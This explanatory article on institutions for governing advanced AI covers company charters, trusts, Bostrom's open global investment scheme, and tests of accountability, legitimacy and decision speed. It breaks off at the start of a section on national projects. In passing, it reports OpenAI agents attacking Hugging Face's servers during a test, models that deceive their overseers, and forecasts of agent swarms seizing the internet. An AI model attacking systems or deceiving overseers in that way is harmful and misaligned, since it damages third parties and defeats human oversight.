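# Benevolent AI governance structures: designing institutions that steer advanced AI toward broad benefit

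## What these institutions are and where the proposals came from

Benevolent AI governance structures are institutions meant to make advanced AI serve people at large, rather than its owners, one government or whoever develops it first. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems that are among the most capable today, and the more capable ones that researchers expect to follow. The proposals range from a clause in a company's charter to a new international organisation, and come from companies, philosophers, governments and campaigners. Some have not been put into practice, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, already operate under others.

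Such an institution has to settle decisions like the following. Suppose that a frontier developer, an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time, plans to release a finished model in two weeks. Its testers then find that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The developer need not have intended this, since Alaga and Schuett point out in *Coordinated pausing* that new capabilities can emerge unpredictably as developers scale models up. The company could release the model on schedule, delay it while engineers add safeguards, keep it for internal use, or stop training models of this kind. In an ordinary company the chief executive makes that choice. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the shareholders elect the board. A government can forbid the release if a law gives it the power. The testers can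 object, resign or talk to a journalist, but neither they nor the people whose networks are at risk have a vote.

On 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that people inside both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most capable models, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and some employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Neither company disputed that the debate took place in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Both replies leave the decision with the company, an arrangement most of the proposals would change.

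### Governance, alignment and product rules

A governance structure is the set of rules that settle who decides, who can overrule or remove the deciders, and on whose behalf they act. Many scholars use "governance" more broadly. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) include the norms and arrangements that arise from technology firms, investors and campaign groups, along with the many kinds of global power that shape outcomes. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* similarly includes every norm, law, process and institution that affects how people research, build and use AI. The narrower meaning is more useful for designing an institution, because a reader can check each part against a charter, a statute or a treaty.

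Alignment is a separate problem from governance and concerns what the AI system itself aims at, and whether those aims match what its developers intended. An obedient model controlled by a company that answers to nobody would still carry out that company's wishes, however narrow, and a company with an admirable charter could still train a model that deceives its overseers. The two problems affect each other, since whoever controls a developer decides how long researchers may spend on testing before training continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

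Ordinary product regulation sets conditions for goods that reach customers, which may be too late for advanced AI. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mills, the models responsible were unreleased, so the harm came before any sale. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Regulation still belongs in a governance structure, because a regulator who can forbid a release is one of the people who can overrule the company. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) treats ownership and control of the developer as one half of governance and government rules as the other.

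### Why ordinary companies and single states may not be enough

A company weighs the costs it expects to pay, but much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Limited liability also caps the owners' losses. Shareholders of a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than $100 billion, even if its model does five times that much damage. The Hugging Face attack did little economic harm, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation for this, but the argument about incentives holds at much lower figures, as long as the damage can exceed what the company stands to lose.

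Competition raises the commercial cost of caution. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a race between developers could reduce safety by making them invest less in safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and make less use of control methods that consume computing power or weaken performance. A developer that waits three months bears all the lost business, while everyone shares the benefit. Its restraint may not prevent the harm, since, as Bostrom notes, another corporation may supply the product that a more scrupulous one has declined to make.

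Amodei has long argued that competition can also push AI companies toward responsible practices, through recruitment, in what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it "almost without fail". This is his own account, Anthropic's strategy depends on the claim, and he gives no count of practices adopted or dropped. He now thinks setting an example is too weak on its own. In September 2026 he called for developers to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, though he concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

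Advanced AI could also concentrate wealth. Bostrom and colleagues wrote about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. They assume that cheap machines could then replace almost all human labour while growth rises by several orders of magnitude. Most people now share in growth mainly through their wages. If machines did the work, the income would go first to the machines' owners, and Bostrom says the richest 1% already hold almost half of global wealth. A government can tax and redistribute, but it does so chiefly for its own citizens, and the United States, home of the leading developers, has about 4.2% of the world's population.

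A large lead in AI could also turn into power over everyone else. The main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Bostrom points out that AGI would allow wide automation of intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military capabilities, which could make coups easier. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Secrecy adds to the danger. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and Vice President Truman learned of it after Roosevelt's death.

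Scholars disagree about what to do with such a lead. Bostrom and colleagues list as one possible remedy a development path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if coordination between states were about to fail catastrophically. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also proposes concentrating development, in one joint project with a monopoly, but aims to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Both positions accept concentration for the sake of safety, but they differ over how far anyone could trust a single state with that power.

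National governments can correct some of what companies get wrong. In Bostrom's account, the host government can block a dangerous product and even shut down development until developers meet its standards. But states compete too, and Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, warns that they may have reason to undercut each other's rules. Ho also notes that the public sector has little expertise in the most capable systems. Another difficulty is that AI advances far faster than political institutions usually move. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

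None of this proves that a purpose-built institution would do better. Bostrom thinks that existing arrangements, in which private companies develop AI under government rules and many people may invest, are already fairly close to the best model available. He argues that property law is old and well tested, while a scheme invented for AGI might fail under pressure or never win the support of those now in power. International organisations are often slow, and in 2025 he knew of none that ran a frontier AI project. The dispute is largely about whether existing law, despite its bias towards owners, would hold up better than a fairer but untried body under extreme pressure, which neither has yet faced.

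### The legal parts

Nearly every proposal combines a few existing legal devices. One is the board of directors, which has final authority over a company's management. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and owes legal duties to the company, but it depends on managers for most of its information. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so a designer who wants to change whom a company serves usually starts by changing how directors are chosen.

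A share usually carries a claim on profits and a vote, but a company's charter can separate the two. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of share that all earn profit but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and 2,000 thousand-vote shares, with equal profit per share, the holders of the thousand-vote shares would have two thirds of the votes and about 0.2% of the profits. Founders use such classes to keep control after selling most of a company. A designer could also give the high-vote shares to a charity or a public body.

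A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose named in its charter. The form protects directors who give up profit for that purpose but does little to make them do so. Bostrom lists lawsuits over a neglected purpose among the ways foreign governments could influence such a company. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can bring such a suit, so a government would first have to invest. He also notes that ordinary boards already have considerable freedom to look beyond immediate profit, so the legal change is smaller than the name suggests.

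A nonprofit has no owners and may not distribute its surplus to the people who run it, but it can control a for-profit company through the right to appoint that company's directors. The company's charter can give it that right even if it doesn't own most of the shares. In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for the benefit of others or for a stated purpose, and a court can enforce their duties. If the purpose is as broad as the good of humanity, there is no particular beneficiary to sue if the trustees breach their duties, so the founding documents have to name someone who can.

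States create a treaty organisation by agreement and give it a staff, a budget and a voting rule. Ho mentions the usual precedents: the International Civil Aviation Organisation, the physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body generally binds only its members, which is a serious limit if a country outside it can train advanced AI. Ho also cautions that AI will differ from aviation, particle physics and nuclear technology, so the precedents are starting points at best.

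An audit is an independent examination of records or systems against a stated standard. Auditors report what they find but usually cannot order a remedy, so an audit changes conduct only if a board, regulator or court acts on the report. If the company chooses what auditors see, they can vouch for little beyond that material.

### Proposals from 2015 to 2026

The first attempt to put these parts together was a research laboratory, OpenAI. In December 2015 it introduced itself as a nonprofit that would seek to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in pledges from its funders (OpenAI, 2015). In 2016 Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote the first version of their paper, which set out criteria for judging any policy on superintelligence, grouped under efficiency, allocation, population and process. In July 2023, amid public calls for international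 oversight, Ho and collaborators from several universities and OpenAI described four possible bodies: an expert commission, an organisation for standards and monitoring, a partnership to widen access, and a joint project for safety research.

In September 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a growing share of its directors. In 2025, Bostrom proposed open global investment, under which people and governments around the world would buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. That October, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit continued to control.

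The calls made in 2026 were about the pace of development, and many came from the developers' own leaders. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The same month OpenAI asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators with continuing access inside each developer, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development. In November Amodei proposed five principles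 for legislation, and Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they were better able to monitor AI. These limits would be based partly on how well a model predicts text. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes Pachocki's plan.

These authors would have to follow the rules they recommend, which gives them knowledge that outsiders lack and an interest in the result. The Indian Express noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay.

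### AI in late 2026

By the middle of 2026 the evaluation group METR could barely measure the leading systems with its existing tests. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also stated that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people, had not arrived by late November. But Mills's sources described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and Pachocki expects that a series of fundamental training advances could come as soon as 2027. A treaty or a new statute can take years to agree,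 so if Pachocki is right about the date, the people who decide whether to release or withhold the next models will do so largely under existing charters and laws.

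## Setting the tests: benefit, accountability, speed and legitimacy

A charter that promises to benefit humanity is almost impossible to break, because nearly every decision benefits someone. Releasing a model helps its users, and withholding it helps the people whose networks it could attack. Judging an institution therefore requires narrower tests that its design can fail. Some concern results, namely who gains and who bears the risk. Others concern decision-making, such as whether the decision-makers answer to anyone, how long they take to decide, and what gives them the right to do so.

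### What counts as broad benefit

Bostrom and colleagues looked for criteria that people of different politics could share. On economic equality, for example, they ask how far the prospect of superintelligence should move a person from the view he or she already holds, rather than arguing for a particular level. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical picture in which every starting point has an arrow showing a direction. It yields twelve criteria under four headings. The approach can't determine how much equality is enough, and it assumes that superintelligence is a real prospect, so anyone who doubts this has less reason to accept the shifts it recommends.

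Efficiency concerns the size of the gains. Progress should come reasonably soon because it could greatly improve health and living standards, and people who die before then would miss those benefits. Safety matters more than usual because the risk of human extinction may not be very small. Someone must also be able to take drastic measures, such as worldwide surveillance, if a failure of coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe, as it might if superintelligence led to a weapon that is cheap and easy to build. Finally, a good path avoids turbulence, since very fast change weakens existing agreements and tempts legislators to pass hasty laws. These aims can conflict, since an institution that approves nothing may be safe but prevents progress.

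Allocation concerns who gets the gains. Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness entitles everyone who shares the risk of creating superintelligence to part of the benefit, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They want this because compensation after a disaster may be impossible. The victim may be dead, or the company may be unable to pay.

They also ask for continuity, meaning protection against extreme concentration of wealth and power, and against a reshuffle that leaves people's future positions unrelated to their present ones. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would rather be sure of control over their own lives than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. That gives them a reason to agree on shares and rights in advance, as insurance. This reason weakens as front-runners emerge, because a company or country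 that expects to win has less need for insurance.

The remaining allocation criterion, epsilon-magnanimity, is named after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. It requires a very rich society to spend at least a small fraction of its wealth on causes that few people oppose except on grounds of cost. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the economy doubled about six times, to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. In a rich enough world, the gap between giving nothing and giving 0.1% would matter far more than the gap between 0.1% and 10%. A designer should therefore prioritize a binding minimum over a generous but voluntary target.

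Population concerns new beings, especially digital minds. Developers can copy software cheaply, so if some of it could suffer, they might mistreat vast numbers of minds without noticing. Copying also threatens elections, because if digital minds could vote, whoever paid for the most copies would win unless society limited copying. But denying them the vote might exclude beings equivalent to humans in every way that matters. Bostrom and colleagues want rules in place beforehand because the number of digital minds could grow very suddenly.

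Under the process criteria, decision-makers need wisdom, technical understanding and the ability to reason from first principles, because old assumptions may no longer hold. They also need either to act quickly or to slow development until they can keep up, and they need to revise norms that stop making sense. Relying on consent may be one such norm. If an AI system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, a person's agreement would no longer show that a deal was fair. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agreement might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser.

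In a series that began with *AI Benefits Post 1* and ended in July 2020, Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, asked the narrower question of what good AI developers could do beyond what the market would provide anyway. His main goal is wellbeing. Extra income probably adds less to wellbeing as people get richer, so even someone who cared only about total wellbeing would have to care who receives the income. He also says that benefits should be fair and broad, and that the people distributing them should create, consult or defer to democratic bodies where possible and be modest about predicting the effects on something as complex as the world economy. He concedes that he is far from solving how to trade these goals off against each other.

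The two accounts can give different answers. A rich person who bears the risk deserves a share like anyone else if risk creates the claim, but most of the money should go to the poorest if wellbeing does. A workable test can identify clear failures without settling that disagreement. A design fails on benefit if safety work gets only the time and money left over from commercial plans, or if an overseer can block useful products indefinitely without giving reasons. It also fails if people bear the risk without any claim on the gains, if one owner or government could end up with nearly everything, or if nobody has the job of asking whether AI systems can suffer.

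### Accountability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, divides accountability into elements that a reader can check separately: an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. If a chief executive releases a dangerous model, for example, the chief executive is the actor and the board is a forum.

Much of what is called accountability lacks one of these elements. A published safety report gives information, but no particular body has to examine it. A public consultation lets people speak before a decision but doesn't give them the right to judge it afterwards. Bovens considers both valuable, but neither meets his definition. The consequences need not come from the forum itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish an agency, but parliament can act on their findings by putting pressure on the minister in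 charge. It can act on an auditor's findings in the same way.

Large organisations bring two further problems. In the first, which Bovens calls many hands, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it. A charter can help by naming the person who signs off each release. In the second, which he calls many eyes, a developer may answer to investors, courts and regulators that apply different standards, and conduct that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

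Accountability also depends on whom the forum serves. Buchanan and Keohane point out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its rules affect. A shareholder-elected board has a similar defect. To pass the accountability test, a governance structure must therefore have every element in place and a forum that acts for the people who would suffer the harm.

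### Legitimacy

Legitimacy means having the right to decide for others and having them accept that right. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish the two because people can believe an institution has that right when it doesn't. A highly persuasive AI system would make it easier to mislead people in this way.

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, distinguishes two kinds of reason for obeying a collective decision one dislikes. Input legitimacy comes from participation, because the decision expresses what the governed want. Output legitimacy comes from results, because the decision serves their common interest and solves problems they couldn't solve individually or through markets. Output legitimacy also requires limits, such as individual rights and independent courts, that stop a majority from abusing a minority. For example, an unelected AI regulator that prevents a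 disaster has some output legitimacy, and a referendum that approves a reckless release has only input legitimacy.

Scharpf adds a precondition for majority rule. People can accept losing a vote if they trust the majority to care about their welfare, and that trust depends on a shared identity. Buchanan and Keohane find no such community at world level, which is one reason they don't require global institutions to be democratic in the way that states are. They also reject the consent of states as sufficient, because tyrannies have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies isn't enough either. Democratic governments tend to disregard foreigners, and a weak state can hardly afford to stay out of a body such as the World Trade Organization. Their own proposal, the Complex Standard, has three parts:

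- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution does not persist in serious injustice, no feasible alternative would do much more good, and its conduct matches its stated procedures and goals.
- Outsiders can get the information they need to judge the institution, and can challenge its goals and the choice of whom it answers to.

The more of the middle part's conditions an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The standard requires institutions to provide information because insiders usually know more than their critics. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. The buyer can't prove that the car is bad but has good reason to suspect it. They wrote about bodies that states create, so a private AI developer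 fails the consent requirement. The rest of the standard can still apply, although trade secrets and security give a developer more grounds for withholding information than most international bodies have.

### Decision speed

Decision speed is the time from a warning or an opportunity to the moment when a binding decision takes effect. It is the sum of several delays:

total time = reporting + convening + deciding + enforcing

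A design is fast enough if the total time from the first warning to the completed response is shorter than the time before harm can occur, which may shrink as AI improves. Suppose testers take two days to get a warning to the board, directors take three days to meet and one to vote, and engineers take five more to withdraw the model. The process takes eleven days, so it fails if the release is ten days away, even though the vote takes only one day.

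The harm a slow committee can do depends on whether a release can go ahead without its approval. If a release proceeds unless the committee stops it, every delay favours release, which could be disastrous if the system is dangerous. Requiring approval first prevents a dangerous release during the delay, although the developer may lose business and the public has to wait for a useful product.

### Where the tests conflict

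More accountability doesn't always mean slower decisions, because people can answer for a decision after making it. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective by nature. A safety officer could halt a release today and justify the halt to the board next week. The prospect of that meeting would still influence the officer, since, as Bovens notes, many people adjust their conduct when they expect a bad judgment. If a decision has to wait for every forum to hear an explanation, ask questions and reach a judgment, however, each added forum adds delay, and forums with different standards may never agree.

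Review after the fact works badly for acts that can't be undone. Once a developer has published a model's files, nobody can recall the copies. This is a reason to let one person stop a release immediately and answer for the decision later, but to require approval before anyone starts a release. Review can also do harm. Bovens warns that overly strict control can stifle managers' creativity and turn agencies into bureaucracies obsessed with rules.

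Only a few people can take part in a decision that has to be ready within days, and Scharpf observes that the search for consensus can prevent any effective solution. A fast decision can still rest on consent, because people can agree to a rule without joining every decision under it. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules, and so has a reason to comply whether or not a particular rule seems useful. Legislators could likewise agree that any model able to break into well-defended networks stays unreleased until an independent body approves its safeguards. An official could then apply that rule overnight, carrying out a decision that many people had taken the time to make.

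Agreement in advance covers only the dangers that someone has foreseen, and Bostrom and colleagues expect many customary assumptions to fail. When an unforeseen danger arises, the official has to use discretion. Buchanan and Keohane warn that the influence of the popular will can become "merely nominal" as power passes down a chain of delegation. Emergency powers could lapse after a few weeks unless a representative body renewed them, which would restore some consent, though by then the body might have little left to decide.

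Finally, popular consent may not lead to competent or accountable decisions. One argument is that advanced AI is technical, most voters and politicians are not experts, and people who don't understand a technology make bad decisions about it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a leader who can't follow a technical argument is at a disadvantage when experts give conflicting advice, but they also note that wide participation can bring in information and perspectives that a small group lacks. Whether a model can break into a hospital's network is a technical question, but engineers have no special authority on how much risk the patients should accept.

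The objection about answerability is stronger. In the chain of delegation that Bovens describes, voters can dismiss a government but never have to explain their own decisions. If a referendum approves a release that goes wrong, no one has to justify it. An institution can ease both problems by letting the public set aims and limits while a named official, with expert advice, makes each decision and answers for it. This does not help people abroad, who had no part in setting the aims.

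### Three test cases

A design can look sound in general and still fail under pressure, so it helps to put the same three events to each one.

In case 1, testers find a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, ten days before a model's release. The chief executive wants to go ahead, a rival plans to release a similar model the same week, and the test results are not conclusive. The design must specify who has to hear the warning, who can halt both the release and the model's use inside the company, and who makes sure staff obey.

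In case 2, owners or leaders want to remove an overseer that has just blocked a profitable model. Investors, the chief executive or a government try to replace its members, cut its budget or withhold information from it. They may also have an override, a power to set aside or abolish the overseer, usually by a supermajority. Overseers can be incompetent or corrupt, so a good design allows removal, but only if the critics prove misconduct to a body they don't control. The block stays in force until that body rules.

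In case 3, people in countries without a vote bear the risk. The developer answers to a board and a government in one country, but its model could disable banks or hospitals in another. Scharpf describes a milder version, in which the German central bank's interest rates could affect unemployment in France, although nobody there had voted for those rates. The design has to specify what outsiders can find out, who must answer them and what they can claim. A payment can compensate them for a risk without giving them a say in whether to take it.

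### Scoring a design

Each case puts a different question to each test:

| | Benefit | Accountability | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: late discovery | Does the design put safety first without blocking the product for good? | Must a named person justify the choice to an independent forum? | Can a halt take effect before release? | Did a representative body agree to the rule in advance? |
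| Case 2: removing the overseer | Does the public purpose survive? | Must the critics prove misconduct to a body they don't control? | Can that body act before the removal takes effect? | Do the people whom the overseer protects have a say? |
| Case 3: people without a vote | Do they share in the gains? | Can they demand an explanation and obtain a remedy? | Does a warning reach them, or someone who acts for them, in time? | Can they challenge the rules? |

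A cell scores 2 if a binding rule provides a good answer and nobody with a stake in the outcome can override that rule. It scores 1 if the good answer depends on someone's goodwill or can be overridden by someone with a stake in the outcome, and 0 if the design offers no good answer. A separate note should record whether anyone has used the rule under pressure.

In case 1, an ordinary company has a voluntary safety policy and no relevant law applies. Speed scores 1 because the chief executive can halt a release within an hour but need not. Benefit scores 1 because the company can change its safety policy at will. Accountability scores 1 because the board can question and dismiss the chief executive but serves the shareholders. Legitimacy scores 0 because no representative body agreed to the rule. Adding these scores would be a mistake, because high speed could then offset a complete lack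 of accountability. It is better to look for the zeros and consider what it would take to remove them.

The scores are rough ranks, and two fair-minded judges could differ by a point in many cells. Outsiders may also lack the facts. A judge can give 0 where a developer withholds evidence, following Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning about secretive institutions, but this is harsh on a developer that has sound security reasons for withholding it. The method also treats the cases as equally important, although a catastrophe in case 1 could leave no gains to share in case 3. It leaves out some failures, such as an overseer that nobody tries to remove because it never objects to anything.

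## Choosing who builds advanced AI: companies or governments

Ownership matters in all three test cases, because a developer's owners usually collect its profits and choose who runs it. A designer can leave advanced AI to companies that work under government rules, or ask a government to build it. Companies build it today, and in 2025 Bostrom knew of no government that ran a frontier project. In 2026, however, the American government restricted access to an Anthropic model, threatened to compel the company to change its terms of service, and talked about taking shares in leading developers.

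### Open global investment, part by part

Bostrom's proposal, open global investment, leaves AGI development with companies but widens their ownership and limits what governments can take from them. His main example is a single American company, AGI Corp, whose shares trade publicly.

Wide shareholding is central to the scheme. Individuals, pension funds, charities and governments from any country, including rival powers, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country. Ideally, organisations with a duty to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part of the company. Anyone could buy shares with one vote, but AGI Corp might sell shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, which would give governments a reason to accept it.

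Foreigners will hesitate to invest if the host government can seize the company as soon as it succeeds. The host would therefore promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise AGI Corp, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their stakes. The company could also hold some of its intellectual property through overseas companies and spread its data centres across several countries.

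Bostrom adds a technical safeguard in which, for example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to AGI Corp's American data centres. The data centres would run only while at least four of the messages arrived, so any six countries could stop them by staying silent, but five could not. This might deter a seizure, but a host country with physical control of the buildings could look for a way round the switch. Six governments could also shut down services that hospitals had come to rely on.

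The proposal offers less on corporate governance. AGI Corp might be a public benefit corporation, its board might meet more often than usual, and directors might have extra resources for internal oversight. The directors would then hear of a dangerous model sooner but would still answer to the shareholders.

The host government would set safety standards and could vet technical staff to keep out spies. Ordinary rule-making may be too slow for the rest of its oversight. Bostrom compares AGI development to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field must use their judgement because nobody can write the orders in advance. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a permanent oversight board. In case 1, officials inside the company could learn the test results almost as soon as its managers did.

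International agreements would be an optional addition to AGI Corp. States could agree on basic safety rules, or reassure countries without AGI through arms control treaties and non-aggression pacts. AGI Corp could start work before any of these existed, whereas a joint project modelled on CERN or the satellite consortium Intelsat would need governments to agree first.

### One company or several

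Several companies could operate under the same scheme, which would be close to the present situation. Competition would push prices down, so customers would receive some of the gains that a monopoly would keep. Investors who didn't know which company would win could buy shares in all of them.

The version with one company requires much more from the host. It might subsidise AGI Corp, restrict rivals' access to advanced chips, let AGI Corp buy its competitors, or require a licence to develop AGI and issue only one. The argument for doing so is safety, since a developer with no close rival could stop for months to test safeguards. Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions, but the choice matters because a monopoly that a government creates and protects has much in common with a national project, even if foreigners own some of the shares.

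### Why Bostrom favours the scheme

Bostrom's argument about inclusiveness uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, since 95.8% of the world's people would have nothing. He adds that governments in many countries would tax shareholders' gains and spend the money on their citizens.

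The calculation assumes that people would own AGI Corp as widely as they own shares in general, but founders and early investors often hold large blocks of a technology company's shares. It also assumes that a national project would give foreigners nothing, but a government could sell them its products or send them aid. A gap of about 0.05 is too small to be conclusive given such rough assumptions. The comparison is still a useful reminder that public ownership in one country excludes nearly everyone in the world.

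The scheme also suits people who already have power. Company leaders and investors would probably resist nationalisation, but they can gain from a wider market for their shares. Politicians and wealthy families who invest would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure, and rival states could hope for a share of the profits even if they lost the race.

Bostrom relies on property law because American promises to other governments have sometimes failed. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill made written agreements on atomic energy, including a commitment to continue full cooperation after the war. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. Even when a treaty has been ratified, American courts will follow a later statute that contradicts it. The Fifth Amendment, by contrast, requires due process and just compensation when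 the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

This protection has limits. Bostrom notes that the government has frozen or seized foreign assets during national security crises. The amendment also protects owners' money better than their control. If a government seizes AGI Corp and pays a fair price, it has respected the right to compensation, but the former shareholders no longer have a vote on how the company uses AGI.

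Finally, the scheme could start quickly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta already have publicly traded shares. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), a polemic against developers that keep their models closed, reports that Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $81.3 billion on 18 November. A listing lets the public buy shares directly, whereas most people could previously invest only through other companies that had a stake.

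Bostrom calls the scheme "very imperfect" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. He wants people to compare it with other proposals, and could imagine coming to prefer one of those. The scheme is meant for the period before full superintelligence, after which he expects governance to need fundamental changes. It also assumes that someone will develop AGI, so it is of little use to people who want to stop AGI development altogether.

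### What a 2% holding gives a country

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a billion shares with one vote each. A country of 40 million people holds 20 million shares, or 2%, split equally between its government and its private investors. These shares cost $20 billion, or $500 per resident.

The developer earns $100 billion before tax. The host country taxes this at 20%, and the company pays out half of the remaining $80 billion. The other country's shares receive 2% of that $40 billion, or $800 million. Its government gets $400 million, enough to give each resident $10, and the other half goes to residents who bought shares. The host country owns no shares but collects $20 billion in tax, 25 times the other country's dividends.

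The country also has 2% of the votes, which can decide a close contest. Now suppose that the founders hold a further 1.5 million special shares with 1,000 votes each and the same profit per share:

- The country's dividends fall by only about $1.2 million, because the founders' special shares earn just 0.15% of the profits.
- The country's votes fall from 2% to 0.8%, since there are now 2.5 billion votes.
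- The founders have 60% of the votes, so they win every ordinary ballot even if all the other shareholders oppose them.

The country still receives nearly all its income but can no longer change an ordinary decision. A charter could require a two-thirds majority for important changes, such as dropping the public purpose, but the founders would need only a sixth of the other votes to reach it. A charter can also give one "golden share" a veto or the sole right to make certain decisions, whatever the other shareholders want.

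Residents who invest through a fund may not vote at all, because fund managers often vote for them. Bostrom writes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares them to elected representatives, though investors count in proportion to their money instead of having one vote each.

### Four criticisms of open investment

**People without capital are left out.** Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence. He replies that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, and that a private company or an American national project would probably give them even less influence. But a government that can't afford $500 per resident can't buy these shares for its people.

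Wei Dai objects that the scheme would also legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who in his view have made the world more dangerous. He turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because he feared adding to the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answers that the founders and investors followed the existing rules, and that society should be reluctant to confiscate their gains afterwards. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra ten percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates near 100%. The host country would collect most of this money too, so foreigners would benefit only if it chose to share.

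**Shareholders want returns.** Another reader of the paper pointed to tobacco and fossil fuels, where the pursuit of profit led people to act against the public interest. Bostrom replies that officials and the heads of charities also misuse their positions, and that governments can restrict harmful products or pay for useful ones. He also expects AGI to affect shareholders' lives so much that they would look beyond dividends. A pension fund that owns part of every large company has some reason to do so, since an AI attack on the banks would damage its other investments. A founder whose whole fortune is in AGI Corp has much less reason to. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from government rules, which would be just as necessary under narrow ownership.

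**The host state can still seize the company.** Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be easier to seize than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves by spreading factories across politically important districts. An AGI company might make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for their lost jobs. He proposes combining legal, political and technical protections so that the state would have more to lose by seizing the company.

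A related objection is that property rights in China are too weak for open investment to work there. Bostrom replies that this makes a Chinese version less likely, not less desirable. The distinction is sound, but he recommends open investment over more idealistic plans partly because it is more feasible, so a low chance of a Chinese version counts against his proposal.

**Wide ownership would not end AI races.** Bostrom accepts that shares in an American company would not persuade China to abandon its own projects, especially since the United States might refuse to export the best systems. He claims only that rivals with a stake would be somewhat less desperate than rivals excluded from a national project. Wide ownership also would not slow a race between American companies, because their shareholders would profit from winning it.

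### The case for a national project

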